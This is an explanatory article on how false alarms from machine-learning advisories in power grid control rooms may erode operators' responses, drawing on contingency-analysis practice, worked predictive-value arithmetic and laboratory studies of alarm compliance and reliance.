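# The cry-wolf effect and machine-learning advisories in power grid control rooms

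## What is a grid advisory, and when is its warning false?

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond more slowly or less often to warnings after experiencing false ones. It is named after the fable of the shepherd boy who raised false alarms about wolves until the villagers stopped coming. The effect matters wherever people decide whether to act on a machine's warning, as operators do in the control room of an electricity transmission grid. These operators monitor the grid and decide which lines to switch, which power stations to turn up or down (redispatch) and, as a last resort, which customers to cut off (load shedding).

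Software supports those decisions with advisories, which are warnings or recommendations that the operator is free to act on or not. Most of this software solves the network's equations each time it runs. Learned tools are newer and produce their advisories with a model trained on data. Engineers like them mainly for their speed. Whether operators would keep heeding them probably depends a good deal on how many of their warnings turn out to be false, and "false" is hard to define on a power grid.

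### From measurements to a warning

Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, describe a control room where people still do most of the controlling by talking to field crews and other control centres. Even at a small or mid-sized grid company, field equipment sends in thousands of measurements every few seconds, such as the flow on a line, the voltage at a substation or the position of a switch. Some measurements are missing or wrong, so nobody can read the state of the whole network directly from them.

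The state estimator deals with that. It fits the measurements to a model of the network and computes the most likely voltages and flows. The point of doing so, according to NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017), is to give the other programs a consistent picture to start from. (NERC is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's reliability standards.)

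Real-time contingency analysis, or RTCA, runs next. A contingency is the possible loss of a line, transformer, generator or other piece of equipment. For each contingency on a list, RTCA removes the equipment from the model, solves for the new flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits of the remaining equipment. The list includes single losses and credible double ones, such as two lines on the same towers. In a region as large as the Western Interconnection of North America, it can exceed 9,000 contingencies, and the program solves each one individually on every run. NERC's standards require an assessment of the grid at least once every 30 minutes. Most companies do one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to solve.

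Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic network. Three lines run in parallel from Seattle to Renton. One is out of service, and the other two are each near 70% of their thermal limit. An operator can work out mentally that if either line is lost, the other has to carry about 140% of its limit, at which point its protective relays disconnect it and the outage may spread. RTCA calculates an overload of 34.8%, a bit under the mental estimate of 40%, presumably because some of the power would flow along other routes. No line is over its limit when this warning appears. The warning describes what would happen if another line were lost, which most likely will never happen.

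RTCA marks a contingency as "harmful" if it would push equipment above 100% of its rating or voltages outside their limits, and as "potentially harmful" once loading reaches 95%. When the program finds no solution, the operator has to treat the case as a possible voltage collapse, and usually phones an engineer to find out whether it is one or the result of an error in the model.

When a result is "harmful" because of an ordinary overload or voltage violation, the operator still judges whether to act. The operator tries free remedies first, such as switching a capacitor, then redispatch, which costs money, and finally load shedding. Violations that would lead to voltage collapse or loss of load have a deadline of 15 to 30 minutes.

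### What learned tools add

Learned tools are used where this chain is slow or has gaps, and speed is the usual argument for them. Manoharan (2026) writes in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* that a full power flow for every contingency is too slow to repeat after each action someone might want to try. Engineers have long used quick linear approximations to pick out the contingencies that need a full solution, but these can pass an unsafe case without anyone noticing. A trained model can do the same sorting, or can estimate the flows after a contingency directly. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (2026) cites earlier work that used a deep neural network to speed up the screening of single losses, and other work with networks that take the grid's layout as input.

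Machine learning has uses beyond screening. A working group of CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, picked five for closer study in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*: forecasting renewable generation, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congestion. ERCOT, which runs the grid that carries about 90% of the Texas load, covers a similar range in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It already uses trained models to forecast the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. It is considering learned tools that would flag telemetry inconsistent with its source, and language models that would recommend actions in an emergency, including load shedding. Anderson and colleagues thought in 2024 that few, if any,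 learned tools for contingency analysis itself had reached a control room.

In most of these proposals, the operator still makes the decision. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes GAIA, an AI assistant for grid dispatch, as explicitly advisory. PJM, which runs the transmission grid across a large part of the eastern United States, takes the same position. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), ruled out autonomous operation and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever". So however accurate a machine-learning tool is, it achieves nothing if the operator, who has had reasons to doubt even the older software, stops paying attention to it.

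### Four outcomes, and a year of warnings

When a tool can only warn or stay silent, each case it assesses has one of four outcomes. If there is a real problem, a warning is a hit and silence is a miss. If the case is safe, a warning is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence.

The hit rate is the share of real problems for which the tool warns, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it warns. Those two numbers describe the tool. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that two other numbers matter more for how people respond. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of warnings that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silent cases that are in fact safe:

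PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

A false alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of safe cases trigger a warning. This is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false, which is the number of false alarms divided by all the warnings rather than all the safe cases. The difference between the two depends on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs among all the cases assessed.

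A worked example makes the gap plain. One assessment every five minutes comes to 105,120 a year. Suppose that the grid is insecure in 0.1% of them, and that a learned tool has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. (These are assumptions for the sake of the sum, not measurements of any tool.) A year then looks like this, in rounded numbers:

| | Tool warns | Tool is silent | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
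| Grid insecure | 100 hits | 5 misses | 105 |
| Grid secure | 1,050 false alarms | 103,965 correct silences | 105,015 |
| All cases | 1,150 | 103,970 | 105,120 |

The PPV is 100 out of 1,150, or about 9%. The operator gets roughly three warnings a day, and a true one every three or four days. The NPV is about 99.995%, so a case with no warning is almost always secure. But 99.9% of all cases are secure, so a tool that never gave a warning would be right nearly as often.

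The reason is visible if the PPV formula uses rates in place of counts:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 0.1%, hits make up 0.00095 of all cases and false alarms 0.00999, more than ten times as much, because there are so many safe cases that even 1% of them far outnumber the hits. At a base rate of 1%, the same tool has a PPV of about 49%. At 10%, its PPV is about 91%, while its NPV falls to 99.4%. A trial during a week of extreme heat, when the grid is often close to its limits, could therefore make a tool look far better than it will look in a mild spring.

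A false alarm rate also means very little unless it is clear what counts as a case. In the example, a case is one assessment of the whole grid. One could equally count each contingency in each run as a case. With 9,000 secure contingencies, the same 1% false alarm rate would then mean 90 false warnings every five minutes, which would make the tool unusable.

Cases also come in clusters. A grid that is insecure at noon is probably still insecure at 12:05, so the 105 insecure assessments might be about nine episodes of roughly an hour each. False warnings will also cluster if the tool repeats its mistake for as long as the conditions last. An operator may well remember episodes rather than assessments, and the PPV counted by episode could differ from 9%.

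Manzey and colleagues assume that operators learn the PPV and NPV more or less accurately from experience, but not the hit rate or the false alarm rate. That seems right for most alarms, because an operator can estimate the PPV by remembering the warnings and how each turned out, while estimating the false alarm rate would also require counting all the safe cases in which no warning came. But the operator has to find out which warnings were true, and this is often difficult on a grid.

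### Three kinds of "false"

A contingency warning is conditional, unlike a smoke detector's alarm, which is a reaction to a fire that is burning now and that somebody can go and see. A typical warning has this form: if this line were lost, that transformer would overload. The screening method in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that a fault occurs and does not estimate how often faults happen. The paper also notes that control rooms typically see contingency results as ranked lists of violations or margins, without explicit probabilities, so operators usually can't tell from the display how likely the fault is.

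The event a warning describes, such as the loss of a line, is usually very unlikely for any one piece of equipment. If a particular line trips unexpectedly once a year and a warning about its loss lasts an hour, the chance that it trips within that hour is about 1 in 8,760. If a warning counted as true only when the event followed, even a tool with flawless calculations would have a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 0.01%.

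Engineers score tools on whether their calculations are right, not on whether the predicted event happens. Manoharan's tests use a full power flow as the reference. A contingency counts as a violation if the power flow shows that it would overload a monitored line, whether or not the contingency ever happens. Operators, however, see nothing happen after most warnings. The calculation may have been wrong, the warning may have been correct but needed no action (a nuisance warning), or it may have been correct and needed action, but the event never came.

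Calculations can be wrong for many reasons. The model may contain a wrong impedance or switch position. RTCA computes where the grid would settle after a loss but leaves out how it gets there, so its simulation can fail to trigger an automatic protection scheme that would act in reality. Anderson and colleagues mention that stability studies, which follow the grid through the disturbance, can resolve contingencies that cause false alarms in RTCA. A learned tool adds its own errors because it only approximates a full power flow.

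Operators can catch some of these mistakes. Experienced operators routinely check their displays against rules of thumb (if a line shows zero flow, they check whether a breaker is open), and an engineer can rerun a suspicious case in a separate study program. A learned tool's warning should be even easier to check, because the operator can compare it with the next RTCA run within five minutes. But the tool and RTCA may both start from the same state estimate. If that estimate is wrong because the model shows an open switch as closed, RTCA will repeat the mistake and the operator will take the false warning for a true one.

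A nuisance warning is calculated correctly but calls for no new action. The overload may be slight and about to disappear as the evening load falls, or the operator may have been working on the problem since the previous run. Whether a correct warning is a nuisance can depend on the control room's policy as much as on the grid. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis* distinguishes preventive from corrective contingency analysis. Under the preventive form, the grid must survive every contingency without any adjustment, so a violation needs a remedy now, such as redispatch. Under the corrective form, the operator only needs a plan for after the contingency, as long as there would be time to carry it out.

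Operators can identify nuisance warnings directly, because a warning is a nuisance if the operator judges it to be one. That judgement may be mistaken, and an operator who dismisses a serious warning will usually never find out. Rules limit operators' discretion. NERC's standards require action once an assessment shows that the grid exceeds an operating limit, and most utilities specify which remedies operators may use against a voltage violation and how quickly they must respond.

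The remaining case is a correct warning that needed action but was followed by no event. The absence of an event is almost no evidence about whether the warning was correct. If a line trips once a year, correct and mistaken warnings about it will nearly always both be followed by no event. Acting on the warning makes it even harder to judge, because the action changes the grid that the warning was about.

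In June 2022, high winds from a storm in Ohio took out dozens of lines during record heat. Operators then studied the simultaneous loss of five elements and called for 500 megawatts of load shedding in advance to prevent a cascading outage. Anderson and colleagues present the episode as a success, and it probably was one. But some customers lost power because of a calculation, and the absence of a cascade afterwards could not show that the calculation was right. The only way to check it is to rerun the study on the saved data.

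It is even harder to judge whether the tool was right not to issue a warning. If it misses an insecure state and the contingency does not happen, nothing reveals the miss unless another program detects it. Operators could easily never hear of the five misses a year in the worked example.

Some advisories can be checked directly because they are not conditional. ERCOT forecasts the charge of the batteries on its grid two hours, a day and a week ahead, and each forecast can later be compared with the measured charge. A warning about odd telemetry can be settled by checking the meter. An operator who works with such tools for a few months will have a fair idea of how often they are right. After the same time with a contingency tool, the operator will mostly remember warnings after which nothing happened, and can't tell which were mistaken unless somebody reruns the cases.

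## Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

In laboratory experiments, false alarms usually make people ignore true ones, but the effect nearly disappears when people have a quick way to check each alarm and enough time to do so. The question is easier to study in a laboratory than in a control room because the experimenter knows which alarms are true and decides how many there are.

Breznitz (1984) gave the idea an early book-length treatment in *Cry Wolf*. Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock and studied how their reactions changed after a threat came to nothing, a change Breznitz called the false alarm effect. The effect appeared in both people's fear and their protective behaviour. In the basic set-up, three successive warnings (A, B and C) led up to the shock. Participants had three minutes to protect themselves, from the start of Warning A until well into Warning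 C, and most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. The book also covers the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

A contingency warning, by contrast, doesn't signal physical danger to the operator, and it competes for attention with phone calls and switching work. Experiments from the 1990s onwards are closer to the operator's situation, because participants had a demanding task to do and the alarms interrupted it.

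### Slower answers, and fewer of them

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had participants respond to warnings while doing a tracking task, paid them for both fast responses and accurate tracking, and varied the PPV of the warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the data, participants mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above, with a clear shift to slow responses at 0.25, the lowest value tested. At middling to low PPVs, the response times were bimodal, clustering around one fast time and one slow time, so an average would describe few of the responses.

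Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal for the experiment's bonuses and penalties. If three warnings in four are false, someone who stops tracking to respond to every warning presumably loses more than the true ones earn. That makes it hard to treat 0.39 or 0.25 as a fixed limit of human patience. With a heavier penalty for slow responses, the shift would probably have come at a lower PPV. Getty and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

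Slow or hesitant responses can also cancel the benefit of true warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two laboratory experiments in which people had to locate hazards in road scenes. When the faulty warnings were only mistimed, an early warning made people about 400 milliseconds faster, even though only 80% of the warnings were reliable. The warnings gave no benefit at any level of reliability when the faults included false alarms. Hazards were also more common in one experiment than the other, so the false alarms may not account for the whole difference.

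People also leave some alarms unanswered. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a mentally demanding task and presented them with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms were green, yellow or red, with cockpit sounds of low, medium or high urgency. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, for example about a quarter when a quarter were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% answered every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were true. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the doctoral dissertation behind the article, also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task only modestly changed response rates.

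### Why matching costs more than all-or-nothing

Probability matching is a poor strategy if the true alarms look just like the false ones, even though it sounds like a sensible compromise. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true. A right decision (answering a true alarm or ignoring a false one) earns 2 points, and a wrong one loses 2.

Someone who matches will answer 30 alarms. Because the choice is blind, only about 9 of those will be true, and the 70 unanswered alarms will include the other 21 true ones. That makes 58 right decisions and 42 wrong ones, which score 32 points. Ignoring every alarm gives 70 right decisions and 80 points.

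The ranking of the two all-or-nothing strategies depends on the stakes. The last column of this table shows the same 100 alarms with a loss of 20 points, instead of 2, for each true alarm that goes unanswered:

| Strategy | Right decisions | Points, equal stakes | Points, ignoring a true alarm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 30 | −80 | −80 |
| Answer 30 at random | 58 | 32 | −346 |
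| Ignore every alarm | 70 | 80 | −460 |

Matching is the second-best strategy in both cases. Because all the alarms look alike, whichever response has the higher expected value for one alarm has it for all of them. All strategies are equally good only when answering and ignoring have the same expected value, as they do when the stakes are equal and the PPV is 0.5.

The table also shows that the cry-wolf effect can be a reasonable response. When the stakes are equal, a participant maximises points by ignoring every alarm. The same reasoning could lead a grid operator into a serious mistake, because an unanswered true warning might end in a blackout.

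### What people do when they can't check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 students and covered a wider range of PPVs than Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant control room, where an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a green or red light for each one. They had five seconds to send the container for rework with a mouse click or let it pass, while also doing subtractions to order chemicals. The alarm task used the equal payoffs from the example above, with 2 points won or lost.

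The alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters changed only the share of bad containers, from 5% to 81%, to get PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and assigned each participant to one of these five conditions. Any difference in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the base rate. The condition with a PPV of 0.1 is closest to the learned tool in the earlier worked example.

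Participants first practised on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded whenever they decided wrongly. They then estimated the number of hits, misses and false alarms. Most estimates were quite close, which supports the assumption that people learn a system's PPV from experience, at least when they get immediate feedback. The experimenters then showed them the true figures.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way of checking an alarm. By the second of two 13-minute blocks, they answered on average about 16% of the alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9, with a marked jump between 0.5 and 0.7. Up to 0.5 the averages look almost exactly like probability matching. But most individuals were doing something else, as the number of participants using each strategy shows:

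| PPV | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some and ignored others | Answered at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored practically all of them. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, and they tended to answer more than matching would predict: 20% at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3 and 66% at 0.5. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these people were reluctant to ignore an alarm. Each average comes from only four to seven people, so the percentages are imprecise.

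All-or-nothing responding was therefore far more common among Manzey's participants, 35 out of 56, than among Bliss's students, possibly because Manzey's participants had practised with feedback and knew the exact odds, which made the better strategy easier to find. Their response rates also moved further apart between the first block and the second. Ignoring alarms also had a practical benefit, because participants with low PPVs completed more chemical orders than those who were busy answering alarms.

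Manzey and colleagues draw advice from this experiment for alarms that nobody can check. If the PPV is above 0.5, the response might as well be automatic, since people will follow nearly every alarm anyway. If it is below 0.5 and misses are dangerous, people should be required to respond every time, as pilots are with an airliner's collision-avoidance system. Neither option suits a grid advisory, which by definition leaves the decision to the operator. An advisory with a low PPV needs some other protection against the cry-wolf effect, and the remaining three experiments tested the most obvious one.

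### What a check changes

In the second experiment, 80 students could check any alarm before deciding. To do so, they opened a menu, picked the container and waited two seconds for an image of its heat distribution, which always showed the true state. This took about eight seconds in total, during which they could not order chemicals.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when the PPV was 0.5 and the outcome was most uncertain. A participant who ignores an alarm at a PPV of 0.1 has a 90% chance of being right, as does one who answers an alarm at 0.9, so checking should hardly seem worth the effort in either case. People did behave roughly this way at 0.9, where answering without a check was the most common response, though most participants still checked some of the alarms.

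The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was participants' most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, even though at a PPV of 0.1 nine checks in ten showed a false alarm. In the two groups with the lowest PPVs, nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, and only two people ignored more than half.

As a result, participants with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions about them. Participants were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, where they more often trusted the alarm without checking it. People seem to mind the risk of ignoring a true alarm more than that of answering a false one, even when they lose the same number of points for either mistake. The chemical plant scenario may have encouraged this. Manzey and colleagues also consider a more general bias, in which being wrong feels more forgivable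 after following a machine than after ignoring it.

Checking alarms left participants less time for their other work. At a PPV of 0.1, the system raises about 42 alarms for every 100 containers, and four of them are true. Checking them all at eight seconds each takes more than five and a half minutes. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, participants completed about 61 chemical orders on average, against about 75 in the comparable groups without a check. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", which is fair under the experiment's points system. On a grid, where missing a problem does far more harm than losing a few minutes, the same habit might be right.

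In their third experiment, with 60 students, Manzey and colleagues made the check more laborious by requiring participants to inspect pressure as well as temperature, which took about 14 seconds. Participants checked somewhat less often overall, but checking remained the most common response from 0.1 to 0.7, and only three participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

A heavier workload had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students could make the same check as in the second experiment but also had a third task, opening and closing valves in a set order to exchange coolant, which took at least 40 seconds each time. At a PPV of 0.1, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7 and 0.9, they mostly answered without checking. Checking was still the main response only at 0.3 and 0.5. Manzey and colleagues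 point out that in 2000 Bliss and Dunn had already found a stronger cry-wolf effect under high workload.

The length of a check seems to matter less than how much other work there is to do. The evidence is a comparison between separate groups of 12 to 16 people per condition, and it covers only one pair of changes. A check that took ten minutes instead of 14 seconds could well have discouraged people from checking.

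### How far students can stand in for operators

The participants were in their mid-twenties on average, and each judged at most 300 containers, including practice. Good performance earned them a bonus of a few euros. Control room operators have years of training and may have to explain a bad decision to an inquiry. Only field studies can show whether professionals respond to false alarms as the participants did.

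Two features of the experiments probably biased the results. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been readier to ignore alarms, especially at a PPV of 0.5, because a miss was no worse than answering a false alarm. Answering an alarm took one click, whereas redispatch costs money and involves other people, so the experiments may overstate how readily people act on alarms with a high PPV.

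The short sessions are a bigger problem for the result on checking. People who could check alarms ignored slightly fewer of them in the second block than in the first, which is encouraging. But even in the longest session, nobody made more than a hundred or so fruitless checks. These experiments can't show whether a person would still check conscientiously after a year in which nine warnings in ten were false, which is probably the most important question for a control room.

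### Checking a warning in the control room

Operators can usually check a warning with the next RTCA run or an engineer's power-flow study. The second and third experiments suggest that operators could therefore keep paying attention to a tool with a low PPV, as long as the check is easy to reach. Letting them start the study from the warning itself would help. The check would be less conclusive than the laboratory one, which was always right, because it relies on a state estimate that may be wrong. Manzey and colleagues leave open how good a check has to be before people use it.

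On an average day, operators should have time to check every warning. The tool in the worked example gives about three a day, so if each study takes ten minutes (an assumption, since this varies between control rooms), checking them all takes half an hour. But warnings tend to cluster, and the most serious violations have a deadline of 15 to 30 minutes, so a single ten-minute study would use between a third and two thirds of the time available. During a storm, the operator is also on the phone to field crews and neighbouring control centres. These conditions are much more like those in the fourth experiment, in which busy people stopped checking and relied on what they already believed about the alarms.

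In a severe storm, when real problems are far more common, the PPV of the tool in the worked example could rise from about 9% to about 91%. An operator who knew this could safely act on most warnings without a check. But operators' expectations will mostly come from quiet days, and someone who has spent months learning that nine warnings in ten are false may go on expecting that. Each participant in Manzey's experiments had the same PPV throughout, so the experiments didn't measure how quickly people adjust when it changes. If operators adjust slowly, they may ignore warnings during storms, when those warnings are most likely to be true.

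## What do missed events do to trust, and are false alarms worse?

When a warning system misses events, people start checking for themselves while it is silent, but they keep responding to its warnings as quickly as before. False alarms often do more damage. In several experiments, they slowed people's response to warnings and made people less willing to trust the system's silence. The second effect could matter a great deal on a grid. The tool in the worked example is silent in about 99% of cases, so it saves operators very little work if they double-check those cases anyway.

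### Two responses and two numbers

Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance from reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when the system warns, and reliance is acting as if there is no problem when it is silent. An operator complies by putting down the phone to look into a warning, and relies by staying on the phone while no warning appears. The idea came from an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

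Meyer argued that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. The reason is easiest to see by comparing costs. If a check always reveals a problem when there is one, checking is worth the effort under these conditions:

After a warning: PPV × cost of overlooking a problem > (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless check

During silence: (1 − NPV) × cost of overlooking a problem > NPV × cost of a needless check

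The NPV doesn't appear in the first line, nor the PPV in the second. In the worked example, there are 1,050 false warnings for every 100 true ones, so an operator should check warnings if overlooking a problem is more than 10.5 times as bad as a needless check. Only 5 of the roughly 104,000 cases without a warning involve a problem, so checking them is worthwhile only if overlooking a problem is more than about 20,800 times as bad as a needless check. If engineers halved the number of false alarms, the 10.5 would fall to about 5 and the 20,800 would hardly change. False alarms therefore give an operator no good reason to distrust silence.

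Whether people behave this way matters when setting the warning threshold, because a lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. Designers of alarm systems usually choose a low threshold because misses seem more dangerous. If Meyer's argument describes real people, this choice lowers compliance and raises reliance. If false alarms also damage reliance, operators don't make use of the absence of a warning, even though it is very trustworthy.

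### Tests with a simulated drone

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had pilots fly a simulated drone between waypoints, search for ground targets and monitor four gauges for system failures. A sound alerted them to most failures. Misses mainly hurt performance on the other tasks, presumably because the pilots kept checking the gauges, while false alarms mainly hurt their response to failures. Compliance and reliance therefore seemed largely separate. The data also provided weak, inconclusive evidence that false alarms lowered reliance.

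Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and tracked their eyes. Eye tracking measures reliance and compliance fairly directly, because a fully reliant pilot has no need to look at the gauges while the alert is silent, and a fully compliant one looks at them as soon as it sounds. One group had no alerts, another had perfect alerts, a third had three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth had three misses and one false alarm.

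| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

(Without alerts, the delay runs from the failure itself.)

Pilots whose alerts mostly missed failures still looked at the gauges within four seconds of an alert, so their compliance was intact. But they had stopped relying on silence and watched the gauges even more than pilots without alerts. Pilots whose system gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look after an alert, then spent extra time checking that it was true. They also watched the gauges during silence about as much as pilots without alerts did, although their system missed only one failure. Under high workload,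 both groups with faulty alerts detected fewer failures than pilots without alerts. Each group had only about ten pilots and ten real failures, so the percentages are rough.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) reports an experiment designed to answer this question. In it, 32 students tracked a drifting target with a joystick and also monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to judge whether the gauge's value had left a permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, for a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%. A fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures, for a PPV of 100% and an NPV of 56%. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of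 error to expect.

Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose aid missed some failures responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds on average, practically the same as the 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no aid took to notice a failure themselves.

To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at tracking errors in the seconds before any alert or failure, when a reliant student would have had no reason to look at the gauge. The average error was 182 in the miss group and 243 in the false-alarm group, against roughly 100 to 130 with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that false alarms hurt reliance more than misses do. But false alarms clearly hurt reliance, even though the students in that group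 knew their aid would never miss a failure.

Dixon and colleagues considered a less worrying explanation for the result, but the response times counted against it. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the same few seconds, so a student might have studied the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. That preparation should have made responses faster, but they were slower. Still, the aid was rarely silent, whereas a grid tool that warns three times a day gives operators much longer quiet periods in which to forget about it.

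### A test with both kinds of error

Each of the two faulty aids in that experiment made only one kind of error, as few real systems do. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, therefore tested systems that made both kinds. Sixty students viewed blurred images of nine digits, each image for two seconds, and decided whether it contained the digit 3, the "threat". Half the images did. In two of the four blocks, a red or green light came on before each image to indicate "threat" or "no threat". Students learned after every image whether they had been right.

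Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance and reliance as shifts in each student's response threshold, meaning how much evidence the student needed before answering "threat". The threshold, c, comes from the student's own hit rate and false alarm rate:

c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. A higher c means more reluctance to answer "threat". The two measures are then:

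Compliance = c without lights − c after a red light

Reliance = c after a green light − c without lights

An invented student shows how this works:

| | Answers "threat" when the 3 is there | Answers "threat" when it isn't | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lights | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Red light | 85% | 50% | −0.52 |
| Green light | 50% | 15% | 0.52 |

This student has a compliance of 0.52 and a reliance of 0.52. A student who ignored the green light would answer "threat" at the same 70% and 30% rates as without lights, and so would have a reliance of zero. Because this method compares aided and unaided decisions, it separates the influence of the lights from a student's general caution.

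In two of the groups, the PPV was 0.90 and the NPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. Compliance was about the same in both, as Meyer's argument predicts. In the other two, the NPV was 0.90 and the PPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. The argument also predicts equal reliance in these two groups, but reliance appeared only at the higher PPV. At the lower PPV, where a quarter of the red lights were wrong, students ignored the green lights even though 90% of them were right.

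With about 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect of the NPV on compliance. The effect of the PPV on reliance is harder to dismiss. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), the final account of this work, reported the same asymmetry in response times as in thresholds, but not in the students' stated confidence. It concluded that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust", which seems about right.

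### Why would false alarms spoil silence?

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm interrupts whatever they are doing, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. Dixon and colleagues suggested that noticeable errors might lower a person's trust in the whole system. In the study by Wiczorek and colleagues, however, students saw a light before every image and got feedback on every error, and false alarms still affected reliance more than misses affected compliance. People may still pay closer attention to red lights than to green ones, and so remember false alarms better.

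A newer experiment further supports this explanation. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the one prone to false alarms, as Meyer predicted. But this result compares the two faulty aids with each other, so false alarms may still have lowered reliance somewhat, though less than misses did.

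Trust ratings in the same experiment fell by similar amounts for both aids, which fits a third explanation, that people may well have a single general opinion of a system. But if that opinion alone governed behaviour, misses should lower compliance, and neither Dixon and colleagues nor Wiczorek and colleagues found that they did. Dixon and colleagues still did not rule out a single process. Perhaps a small loss of trust is enough to make people start checking when the system is silent, while it takes a large loss to make them hesitate over a warning.

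That would fit the remaining explanation, that people fear causing a miss and so stop relying on a system at the first sign of unreliability. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this by changing the story around a task. Seventy-two students searched blurred images for a target with help from an imperfect system, and could give up 2 points to look again before risking 10 on their answer. Half believed they were screening for cancer and half believed they were sorting two types of tissue, but the points were the same for both groups.

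Students who thought they were looking for cancer often rechecked after both kinds of indication when the system had a PPV of 0.6 and an NPV of 0.8. Students sorting tissue with the same system rechecked much less. Even when the PPV and NPV were equal, people rechecked "no target" more often than "target". Wiczorek and Meyer took this as evidence for the fear of misses, but advised caution because the story made no difference with the other two systems. Each combination of story and system also had only about 12 students.

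People also judge misses more harshly than false alarms when they can see the errors. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 people image sequences in which a simulated AI was supposed to mark everyone near a railway track but sometimes made mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated flawless sequences 95 on average, those with false alarms 79 and those with misses 65. The rating fell to 38 if the AI missed someone on the track right in front of the train, even though participants knew that it could not judge danger. Misses and false alarms got similar ratings when they involved people standing farther away and clear of the train's path.

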